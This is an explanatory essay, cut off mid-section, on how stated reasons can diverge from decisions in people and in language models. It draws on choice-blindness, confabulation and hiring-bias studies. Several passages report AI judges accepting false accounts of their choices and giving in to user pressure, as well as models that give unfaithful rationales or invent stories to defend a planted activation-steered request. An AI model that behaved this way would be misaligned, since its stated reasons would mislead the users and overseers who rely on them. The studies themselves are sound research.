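# When explanations change the reasons people and AI models give but not what they decide

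## How stated reasons and decisions can come apart

People who make decisions about others usually have to give reasons. A loan officer notes why she turned an applicant down, and a judge writes an opinion. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text, now also give a few sentences of reasons when they grade an answer or pick a candidate. Readers tend to assume that stated reasons describe how the decision was made. Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that this assumption can be wrong for people, and AI researchers have since found similar cases in language models.

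Many AI systems now explain their output. If people who read these explanations start giving different reasons for their decisions but still make the same decisions, the explanations may have changed how they think, or only what they write down.

### Reasons, processes and explanations

A *decision* is the recorded outcome, such as a verdict, an approval or rejection, or a model's final answer. A *stated reason*, or rationale, is what a person or model says in support of a decision, before or after making it. The *decision process* is the set of considerations and operations that produced the decision. Researchers can record decisions and stated reasons, but they have to infer the process.

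A *displayed explanation* is an account of an AI output shown to the person or model who must act on it. It can be a set of scores for how much each input counted, a paragraph of text, or a step-by-step trace. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models audit restaurant recommendations that came with step-by-step traces, some with a separate step for each of the customer's requirements. The researchers filled in the traces from a template, so they don't record any actual checking, but the models still received them as input to the audit.

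The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an action, reasons that motivate the agent, and reasons that explain what the agent did. For example, a tax on sugary drinks might reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for a government to adopt it. If ministers backed the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity still justifies the tax, but it is not why they acted, or not the only reason. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason (discussed in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). On his view, such a case lacks a causal link between the reason and the action.

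*Confabulation* is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. In a well-known experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but explained their choice by features such as softness or colour. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines three participants who all say that they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so her explanation of her choice is true even though the pairs were identical. Roberto chose his pair only because of its position but doesn't know this, so he confabulates. Swati also chose hers because of its position, but she thought she was being asked for a good reason to prefer that pair, not for how she came to choose it.

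Bortolotti would define confabulation a little more widely, as an explanation not grounded in the relevant evidence, because a person can say something true by accident. In her fourth case, Freya picks a nightgown because of its position but says she picked it because it was softer. It is in fact softer than the others, so comparing the nightgowns would seem to confirm her answer, even though softness was not why she chose it.

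Sincerity is also hard to check. Choice blindness is the failure to notice when an option one did not choose is presented as one's choice. In experiments on it, some participants notice the switch but play along. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ten participants did not mention the switch at the time, and nine of them later said they had thought it was part of the experiment.

Research on AI systems usually contrasts faithful explanations with plausible ones. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the model's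 real grounds. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also argue that human ratings cannot establish which explanations are faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

A faithful reason can also sound odd. US lending rules require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender must say so, even if it's hard to see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed in the applicant's record.

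### Four possible results

When researchers add an explanation and compare what happens with and without it, stated reasons can move or stay, and so can decisions.

| | Decisions stay | Decisions move |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons stay | No visible effect | New verdicts, old reasons |
| Stated reasons move | Old verdicts, new reasons | New verdicts, new reasons |

We would expect an explanation to have no visible effect if reviewers ignored it or already knew what was in it. Chen and colleagues came close to the opposite result, in which both the stated reasons and the decisions change, by changing the evidence rather than the trace. They added evidence labels, which identify the restaurant each customer review is about. Without the labels, the stated reason in about 60% of wrongful rejections was an inability to tell which restaurant a review described. The labels eliminated that reason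 and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, though some models still rejected sound recommendations.

Decisions can also change without the stated reasons mentioning the cause. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), changing how a report was framed flipped between half and four-fifths of the decisions selected for the test, but the models acknowledged the framing only 20 to 68% of the time.

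Clear cases in which the stated reason changes and the decision stays the same are harder to find. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a partial case, from an experiment that changed the options but added no explanation. The researchers gave both options in a hospital decision the same middling value on one attribute at a time. GPT-5-mini changed its choice in 9 to 24% of prompts, depending on the attribute, and changed the attribute it named as its reason in 17 to 43%. Its choices were more stable than its stated reasons, but they still changed.

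### When "no change" is not yet a finding

An invented example shows how much evidence is needed to establish that decisions did not change. A lender randomly splits 200 reviewers into two equal groups. Each reviewer judges one loan application and writes down the main reason for the decision. One group sees only the application, while the other also sees an AI system's explanation, which gives income the highest score. Each group rejects 40 applications, but 30% of reviewers cite income without the explanation and 60% cite it with the explanation.

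It is tempting to conclude that the explanation changed the reasons and left the decisions alone. The first half of that holds up. The standard error of the difference in reasons is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.067,

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. The true increase in citing income plausibly lies between 17 and 43 points.

For the decisions the same calculation gives

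√(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.069,

which again makes an interval of roughly 13 points either way (13.6, more exactly), this time around zero. The explanation might be causing ten extra rejections in every hundred applications, or preventing ten. If it truly raised the rejection rate from 40% to 50%, an experiment of this size would detect the change only about three times in ten.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges and found that plausible explanations cut their rejection of wrong answers by about 13 points on average. The lender's experiment could barely have ruled out an effect of that size.

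Researchers often treat "we found no significant difference" as if it meant "there is no difference". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one social psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a nonsignificant result. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. Researchers can instead choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out differences at least that large. In back pain research, that smallest difference is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the point at which patients begin to report feeling slightly better.

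This method, called *equivalence testing*, reverses the usual starting assumption by supposing that a difference of at least the chosen size exists. To reject that assumption, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against each bound, and both must succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. Lakens illustrates the method with a failed replication of a study that had linked exposure to organic food with harsher moral judgments. The two groups, of 95 and 89 people, averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and the test ruled out differences larger than 0.384 points.

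Say the lender would care about a shift of 5 points in either direction. The 90% interval for the rejection rate runs 11 points each way, well past both bounds. The result is neither different from zero nor equivalent to it, and Lakens calls such results undetermined. To shrink the 95% interval to 5 points either way, the lender needs

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 738,

or about 740 reviewers per group. Even that is a bit lean. If the explanation had no effect whatever, chance differences between groups of 740 would still make the equivalence test fail about three times in four. Lakens's sample-size formula, applied to these rejection rates, asks for about 1,640 per group to have an 80% chance of success.

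### Switches that cancel

If the lender runs the larger experiment and the rejection rates still match, the explanation had no effect on average, but individual decisions could still have changed. *What's the Harm?* (2022) gives the standard way to analyze this for yes-or-no outcomes. Each person has one outcome under each of two conditions, and the effect on that person is the difference between them, which can only be +1, 0 or −1. Here, the effect is +1 for a reviewer who would approve without the explanation and reject with it, and −1 for the reverse. If the effect is +1 for 20 of every 100 reviewers and −1 for another 20, the average effect is zero even though 40 of every 100 decisions have changed.

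The same rejection rates could also result from even more switching, or from none. At most, all 40 reviewers who would have rejected could approve and 40 of the other 60 could reject, for 80 switches in total. Statisticians call the hypothesis of a zero average effect a weak null hypothesis, and *The role of randomization inference in unraveling individual treatment effects* (2023) stresses that it does not restrict any individual effect. The lender cannot tell how many reviewers switched, because no reviewer judges the same application afresh under both conditions.

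With language models, researchers can ask the same question with and without a written rationale. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) did this in an experiment on affordable housing. After writing a rationale, Phi-4 chose differently in 29.7% of cases, but its average shift was only −0.011, so the switches almost entirely cancelled out. Gemma 3 chose differently in 35.3% of cases with an average shift of −0.356, so nearly all its switches went in the same direction.

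Some of Phi-4's switching is probably unrelated to the reasons it gives. When the model chose first and wrote its rationale afterwards, 20.6% of its choices differed from its direct choices, and the rationale could not have caused those differences because it had not been written yet. Comparisons of matched pairs therefore need a baseline for how often a model's choices change regardless of the rationale.

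### More than one sufficient ground

The process behind a verdict can change even when the verdict stays the same in every case. The online Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) describes a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Either shot was enough to kill him, so neither was necessary. Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened but for that act, so neither of them killed Ben. Courts do not accept this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law holds each culpable defendant liable when each one's act would have been enough to cause the harm. The law also recognises pre-emption, where one sufficient cause takes effect first and the other never operates.

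Suppose a loan applicant has a low income and a string of missed payments, and the lender's policy requires rejection for either one. Without the explanation, a reviewer checks the payment history first, finds the missed payments and stops reading. With the explanation, she checks income first and stops there. She rejects the application both times but gives a different true reason each time.

Such cases are a problem for some tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on an assumption, which they describe but don't defend, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with identical decisions must be unfaithful. The reviewer with two sufficient grounds is a counterexample, at least for a single decision. Experiments that cut or alter a model's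 chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, have the same problem, since an unchanged answer may only mean that the model had another way to reach it.

People also act on several reasons at once, and have to choose among them when a form asks for the main one. The extra mentions of income in the lender's experiment could have come from reviewers who weighed income because the explanation drew their attention to it, from reviewers who had always weighed it alongside other things and now happened to write it down, or from reviewers who never weighed it and took a respectable reason from the screen. The forms would look the same in each case, and the verdicts might too, so we may need other evidence to show that a stated reason describes the process behind a decision.

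## Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, found by accident that position influenced shoppers' choices. They had tried to sway shoppers with the smell of the clothes, which didn't work. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality, and people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and most looked worried about the question or the person asking it.

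### Reasons that anyone could have given

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why did you choose that?" from common theories about what causes what, rather than from memory of the decision. A shopper judges what would plausibly make someone prefer a pair of stockings, and the knit seems a plausible cause while the pair's position on the table does not. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

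On this account, stated reasons are often true because common theories are often true. They are wrong when few people would suspect the real cause. In another of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt a later answer. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the rate of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained answers such as "Tide" by saying that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. People also made the opposite mistake. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, 55% of viewers reported that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though it had no detectable effect.

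If people draw their reasons from common theories, a stranger should be able to guess those reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file and only answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person.

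| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the facts' real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know what counts as a sign of intelligence. The participants were wrong about the other three ratings, and the observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who knows only the general situation.

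The table is limited evidence because each correlation rests on five facts and on group averages. A participant who correctly reported an unusual influence on her own rating would have counted as noise. Other psychologists who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them, and self-reports are accurate in some settings. Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in their experiments. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have settled the choice without being the main consideration, so a shopper who named the knit could have been right that it mattered more.

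*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, people may know the process even when they can't identify its causes, and questions asked afterwards test their reasoning and memory rather than introspection. This may answer the sceptics, but it doesn't help anyone who reads a stated reason to learn what caused a decision to go one way rather than the other.

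The stockings data also can't show which shoppers were wrong. The four-to-one preference describes the shoppers as a group, and some of them may, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, have described their own choice correctly. To show that a particular person had given a false reason, researchers needed a case where they knew the reason could not be true.

### Swapping the chosen face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to study how people explain choices they did not make. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some rounds, though, each photograph hid a second card showing the other face. The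 experimenter slid the hidden card across while his sleeve covered the original, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. Some had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had no time limit. The experimenter asked for reasons after all three swaps and after three ordinary choices. The researchers dropped two people who had seen through a clumsy performance of the trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them immediately, or 13%.

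Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and asked anyone who had noticed something like it to pick out the switched faces. The researchers counted every correct pick, even those by people who also picked faces that had never been switched, but the total came to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps than the others. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

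The researchers then compared the reasons people gave for swapped and for real choices. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, and the reasons were about equally long. People were no more likely to laugh, or to have nothing to say, when explaining a choice they had not made. They did question their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

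Some reasons could only have come from the photograph the participant had not chosen. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked her dark hair. Dark hair cannot have been her reason, because she decided before she was handed the wrong photograph. Other reasons fitted only the original choice. One man, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. The researchers put a report in either group only if all three raters agreed. Many reports, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either photograph, so there is no way to tell where they came from.

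Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that, if false reasons sound just like ordinary ones, ordinary ones may be false too. On this reading of their results, confabulation is the norm, and the claim that people report their reasons truthfully needs an argument. To look for subtler differences, Johansson, Hall and colleagues collected new reports from 80 people for *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). In half of the interviews the experimenter kept quiet, and in the rest he encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. After removing the swaps that people had detected and some faulty recordings, the researchers had 228 reports on real choices and 163 on swapped ones.

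The researchers first compared reports about real and swapped choices on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, pronouns, verb tenses, variety of vocabulary, and features that other researchers had linked to lying. Two measures differed, and only in the longer reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words for real choices and 7.8% for swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared when the researchers checked the 2005 reports, and neither survived a correction for the number of comparisons. With that many tests, we would expect a couple of differences by chance.

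They also used latent semantic analysis, which represents words as points in a space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They built the space from a million words of Swedish, averaged the points for the words in each report, and compared the two sets of averages. The result was much the same as with the ratings and the word counts. The researchers admit that this doesn't prove the two sets of reports were alike, but the word counts were sensitive enough to show more than twenty differences between men's and women's reports.

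The radical reading still doesn't follow. A witness who remembers a red car and a witness who imagines one may both say "it was red", and counting their words won't show which one remembers it. The analysis shows that nobody could identify the false reports by their style. It doesn't show how many of the reasons given for real choices were true.

### Noticing without objecting

All of these results are evidence of confabulation only if participants did not notice the swap. Some may have noticed it, said nothing, and played along by giving reasons for a choice they knew they had not made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* measured how far people's pupils dilated during the experiment to look for responses to the swap that they did not report. It presents its pupil and behavioural data as evidence of covert detection.

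The 2005 interviews suggest that playing along is not the whole explanation. Of the participants who had given no sign of noticing, 84% believed that they would have spotted such a switch. Many were surprised when they learned what had happened, and some did not believe it. Failing to look at the faces doesn't explain the missed swaps either. In an earlier version on a computer, eye tracking confirmed that 18 participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they detected only 37% of the swaps.

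Preferences between strangers' faces may also be so weak that there is little to remember. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried choices closer to everyday life. They invited 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket to taste two jams and smell two teas, choose the better of each pair, then try the chosen one again and explain the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider inside, so an experimenter could turn them over and serve the jam the shopper had rejected. Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, even counting anyone who remarked that the second taste seemed stronger or sweeter. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who had received what they chose, at about 8 out of 10.

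The supermarket data give the objection only partial support. Shoppers who noticed a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, as we would expect if strong preferences help people notice a swap. The tea data showed no such pattern. The researchers also promised half of the shoppers a packet or jar of whatever they chose, expecting this to make them pay more attention. Those shoppers detected fewer of the tea swaps than the other shoppers did (20% against 46%) and about as many of the jam swaps.

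Results from other experiments are just as mixed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* compared questions about what children liked with questions such as which of two toys was faster, and found that children were just as prone to choice blindness on the personal questions. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones. Strong opinions seem to help people notice somewhat more often. In surveys that secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, well above the 13% for faces.

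If people's preferences were weak, choice blindness would be less surprising, but the reasons they give would be no more accurate. Someone who barely preferred one face and then explains the choice confidently and in detail is still describing a decision that did not happen that way.

### Annotators and the answers they rejected

Companies train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer uses many such picks to train a *reward model*, which scores answers to guide the language model's training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice blindness experiment on this task. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single answer, presented it as the one the annotator had chosen, and asked for a justification. On four of those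 pages, it was the answer the annotator had rejected.

Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Their justifications for the other swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as much time to write. Wu had several language models sort all 200 justifications by comparing them with both answers, then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Share of the 200 swaps |
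|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |
| The answer the annotator had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

The third row contains the clearest confabulations. In one, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The annotator chose an answer that explained the link with Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet that only the moon and the sun outshine. The annotator praised this second answer as specific and accurate, and cited the planet's brightness.

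In over a third of cases, the annotators wrote about the answer they had actually picked, though it was no longer on the screen, so the 91% is not a rate of confabulation. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory, but it could also be ordinary memory, if the annotators remembered their choice and did not reread the page. Either way, the different answer on the screen did not replace their reasons. Those reasons were about the answer they had picked, but this doesn't show that the reasons had led them to pick it.

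The experiment also helps answer the two earlier objections, politeness and covert awareness. Politeness towards an experimenter matters less on a web page, though workers needed an approval rating of at least 95% to take part, which gave them another reason not to complain. Some annotators were aware of the swaps: 11 objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Excluding those 20 leaves 30 annotators who let all 120 of their swaps pass and gave no sign of having noticed, then or later.

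Weak preferences are harder to rule out here. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so many of the pairs must have been close calls.

### Judges told that they chose the other answer

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Wu gave 200 pairs of answers to fifteen models from eight developers, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these is among today's strongest models. Each model picked an answer and explained why. Wu then congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

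This is an easier test than the one people face, because the model's first reply stays in the conversation, where the model can process it again. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in between 4% and 33%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen the second answer for steering the conversation towards practical steps and had called the first vague. After the false statement, it switched to the first answer, calling it clear and focused, and criticised the second as a confusing tangent.

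In a second version, the models first gave only a letter, with no reasoning. Wu's abstract reports that acceptance rose from near zero to over 50% without the reasoning, but that was only one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six rejected the false statement almost every time, with or without their earlier reasoning. Wu infers that some models catch the error by comparing it with their own explanation, while others go back to the original answers. The letter was still in the conversation in every case, so the models that accepted the false statement contradicted a choice recorded a few lines earlier.

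Pressure had a much larger effect. In a third version, the message described the model's choice correctly but added that the user thought the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Models that had firmly corrected a false account of their choice usually abandoned the choice when the user disagreed with it. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data. (For the other two, a coding error had mixed pressure with the false statement.)

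Only some of this resembles choice blindness in people. A participant holding the wrong photograph explains a choice that is already over, whereas a judge that gives in to pressure changes both its decision and its reasons. The calm version is closer to the human experiments, but a model that accepts the false statement may still reverse its verdict, as DeepSeek-V3 did. As with the shoppers and their jam, the models were easier to mislead when their preferences were weak. They accepted the false statement more often when their first choice had gone against the human label, which Wu used as a sign of a weak preference.

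Wu's last experiment tested how false preferences would affect training by reversing a growing share of the labels used to train two small reward models. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved once 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. The usual measure, how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. When half were wrong, using the reward model to select the best of many answers worked no better than picking at random. Reversing labels for pairs where the choice was close did far more harm than reversing the same number where it was clear.

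These figures show the effects bad labels can have, but the swaps in the human experiment did not produce any bad labels, because the annotators had clicked on their real choice before the page changed. The swaps do cast doubt on whether a written justification is evidence for the label it accompanies.

### Explaining a random choice

Researchers can have a language model make a choice that has no particular reason behind it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software that runs it often draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can therefore be identical until the draw and then produce different choices. Nothing inside the model before the draw can explain the difference.

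In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained a secret choice of its own. When asked later what they had chosen, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, both models named it correctly in all 160 cases.

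The models gave reasons for whichever choice a random draw had put into the conversation. If the text already contained both a choice and a reason, they repeated that reason. So they could report an existing reason, but they produced one just as readily when none existed.

This is cleaner than the card trick in one respect, because there was no earlier choice that the models could have covertly noticed. It is also narrower, because a model may favour some options for reasons that its explanation describes correctly. Those reasons would account for the probabilities but not for the result of a particular draw.

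### Defending a planted request

The experiments so far gave people and models false information about what they had chosen. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered what models took their task to be. He recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to write a haiku about, for example, a quark. He then added that pattern to the model's activity while it processed a request for a haiku about a cellphone, without changing the text of the request.

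Ou tested six reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on eight topics each and asked them to quote the request word for word. In 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic, they gave the planted topic. For the four models whose poems he could score reliably, 99% of the poems were also about the planted topic. Warnings seldom helped. Even with a note in the prompt that the user had asked for a haiku about a cellphone, fewer than 5% of the poems were about the real topic alone.

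The warnings changed the reasoning. In one of the models, 29% of the chains of thought written after a warning made up a story to explain the conflict, in which the user had changed their mind or made a mistake. These stories became more common as the warnings became more explicit, rising from 8% after a vague remark that something was off to 46% after a warning that named the real topic. In the other chains, the model carried on with the planted topic. This comes close to the pattern in which reasons change and decisions don't, since a warning led the model to give a different account of what it was doing but it usually still wrote the same poem.

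Ou calls this confabulation. The stories about the user were false but not unreasonable. If the request appears to be about a quark and a later sentence mentions a cellphone, it is sensible to guess that the user changed their mind. Someone had planted the false premise the models were reasoning from, and nothing in their chains of thought suggested this. All six models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and few users will ever face this kind of intervention. Even so, the results show that a chain of thought can be coherent, respond to new evidence and still be wrong about the request that prompted it.

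### When the false reason affects the next choice

In the card trick, only the reason changes and the decision stays the same, but the swap may also affect later preferences and choices. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that in earlier experiments people came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. Wu cites two further results from Johansson, Hall and their colleagues. In one, people's false preferences between faces carried over into later choices. In the other, the researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how those people intended to vote.

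These findings don't show that giving the reason changes the preference. Someone who explains why she chose a face also believes she chose it, and that belief alone might change her preference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare people who explain a swapped choice with people who receive one but aren't asked to explain it.

Language models show a similar carry-over, and in their case there is some evidence about the cause. In Shkolnikov's experiment, once a random choice had entered the conversation, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tends to stick with its first answer if it can see that answer when it decides again. When the researchers displayed the same answer but told the model that it came from another model of similar size,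 the tendency almost disappeared. The answer was the same both times, so the model's tendency to stick with it depended on whose answer it was said to be.

In an experiment on explanations, the order of events matters because a reason given after one decision may influence the next. If a reviewer has to justify each of her verdicts on fifty loan applications in a row, she already has the first justification in mind when she opens the second application. A researcher who compares only the first verdicts could find no effect, even if later verdicts drift towards the reasons the reviewer has been writing down.

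## Choosing the same kind of candidate for changing reasons

In the card trick, researchers could recognise some false reasons because they had switched the photograph, but employers explain choices they actually made. A manager who hires a man and says she wanted his experience is citing something true about him, and his file can't show whether she would have turned him down without it. To test her reason, researchers have to give the experience to another candidate and see whom managers hire.

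### Education or experience

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six experiments on how people justify biased choices in hiring and college admissions, some about gender and some about race. They use "casuistry" to mean reasoning that makes a biased choice look principled. They argue that people inflate the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate has.

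*Divided Minds, Divided Morals* (Payne and Cameron, 2015) describes the experiment on hiring a construction foreman. Participants read a pack of résumés in which two candidates stood out. One had more education than experience, and the other had the reverse. The researchers randomly varied which of the two was a man and which was a woman.

Participants chose men most of the time. They cited education when the man had more of it, and experience when the woman was more educated. Both are sensible things to want in a foreman, and an employer who read any one justification would have had no grounds to object.

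### What the swap can prove

Suppose 100 evaluators see version A, in which the man has more education, and another 100 see version B, in which the woman does. In each group, 60 think education matters more, and nobody cares about gender. So 60 evaluators choose the man in version A and 40 choose him in version B. In each version, 60 people truthfully cite education as their reason. Men win 100 of the 200 decisions. That total would be the same whatever share of evaluators preferred education, because anyone who picks the man in one version would pick the woman in the other.

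Now suppose instead that 80 evaluators choose the man in version A and 60 choose him in version B, and that everyone cites the qualification on which their own candidate is ahead. Men win 140 of the 200 decisions, and mentions of education fall from 80 in version A to 40 in version B. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, so we can treat them as the same hundred people. If 80 of them would choose the man in version A and 60 would choose him in version B, then at least

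80 + 60 − 100 = 40

would choose him in both. These 40 people would praise his education in one version and his experience in the other. Neither qualification can be what made them prefer him to the woman, since they would also have preferred him if she had had it and he had not.

Eighty people chose the man in version A and cited his education. Between 40 and 60 of them would have chosen him even if the woman had been the educated one, and the other 20 to 40 would have switched to her. Those 20 to 40 gave an accurate reason, but in the same words as everyone else. So the experiment can show that many of the justifications are wrong about what decided the choice, but not which ones.

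Some of the 40 may still have needed the man to be better on one count, and might have hired the woman if she had been better on both. For them, his education made it possible to act on a preference they had for other reasons. Norton and colleagues seem to mean this when they write that casuistry "licenses" biased judgments.

Researchers can give both versions to the same language model in separate conversations. If it repeatedly picks the man in both and cites a different qualification in each, it is not applying one fixed ranking of education and experience. Researchers also need a version without names or genders to learn which résumé the model prefers based on qualifications alone.

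### Could the evaluators have meant it?

Reasonable employers disagree about whether education matters more than experience, but random assignment spreads those disagreements evenly over the two versions, so they can't explain the results.

A better defence is that the right criterion depends on the candidate, but this doesn't easily explain both results. An evaluator might think a female foreman needs experience on building sites more than a man does, because her crew will be sceptical of her. That would explain choosing an experienced man over an educated woman. But the same evaluator should then be impressed by an experienced woman, and less inclined to pass her over for an educated man. To defend both choices, the evaluator would have to believe that experience matters most when the woman lacks experience, and that education matters most when she lacks education. The evaluator could instead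 say that men make better foremen, but then gender is the reason, and the original explanation left it out.

It is harder to rule out that evaluators had no settled view until they read the résumés. Someone who has never compared education with experience may warm to the man, dwell on his strengths and conclude that those strengths are what the job needs. Her stated reason then accurately describes how she weighed the criteria in the last step of her decision, but doesn't explain why she weighed them that way. This differs from the confabulation in the stockings experiment, where the knit may have played no part in the choice.

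Some evidence supports this reading. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), participants' levels of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified the choice. A second experiment found that the justifications also arose while people were still evaluating the candidates, not only afterwards. Payne and Cameron add that, in later experiments by Norton, Vandello and Darley, this kind of reasoning impaired people's memory of the criteria they had used. We would not expect someone maintaining a deliberate cover story to forget those criteria, although forgetting them doesn't prove sincerity.

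### Rewriting the job description

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen measured people's hiring criteria directly instead of relying on the reasons they gave. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, summarises those experiments and reports an attempt to repeat them. Evaluators considered men and women for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. They judged what each applicant was like and how much qualities such as toughness or communication skills mattered for the job.

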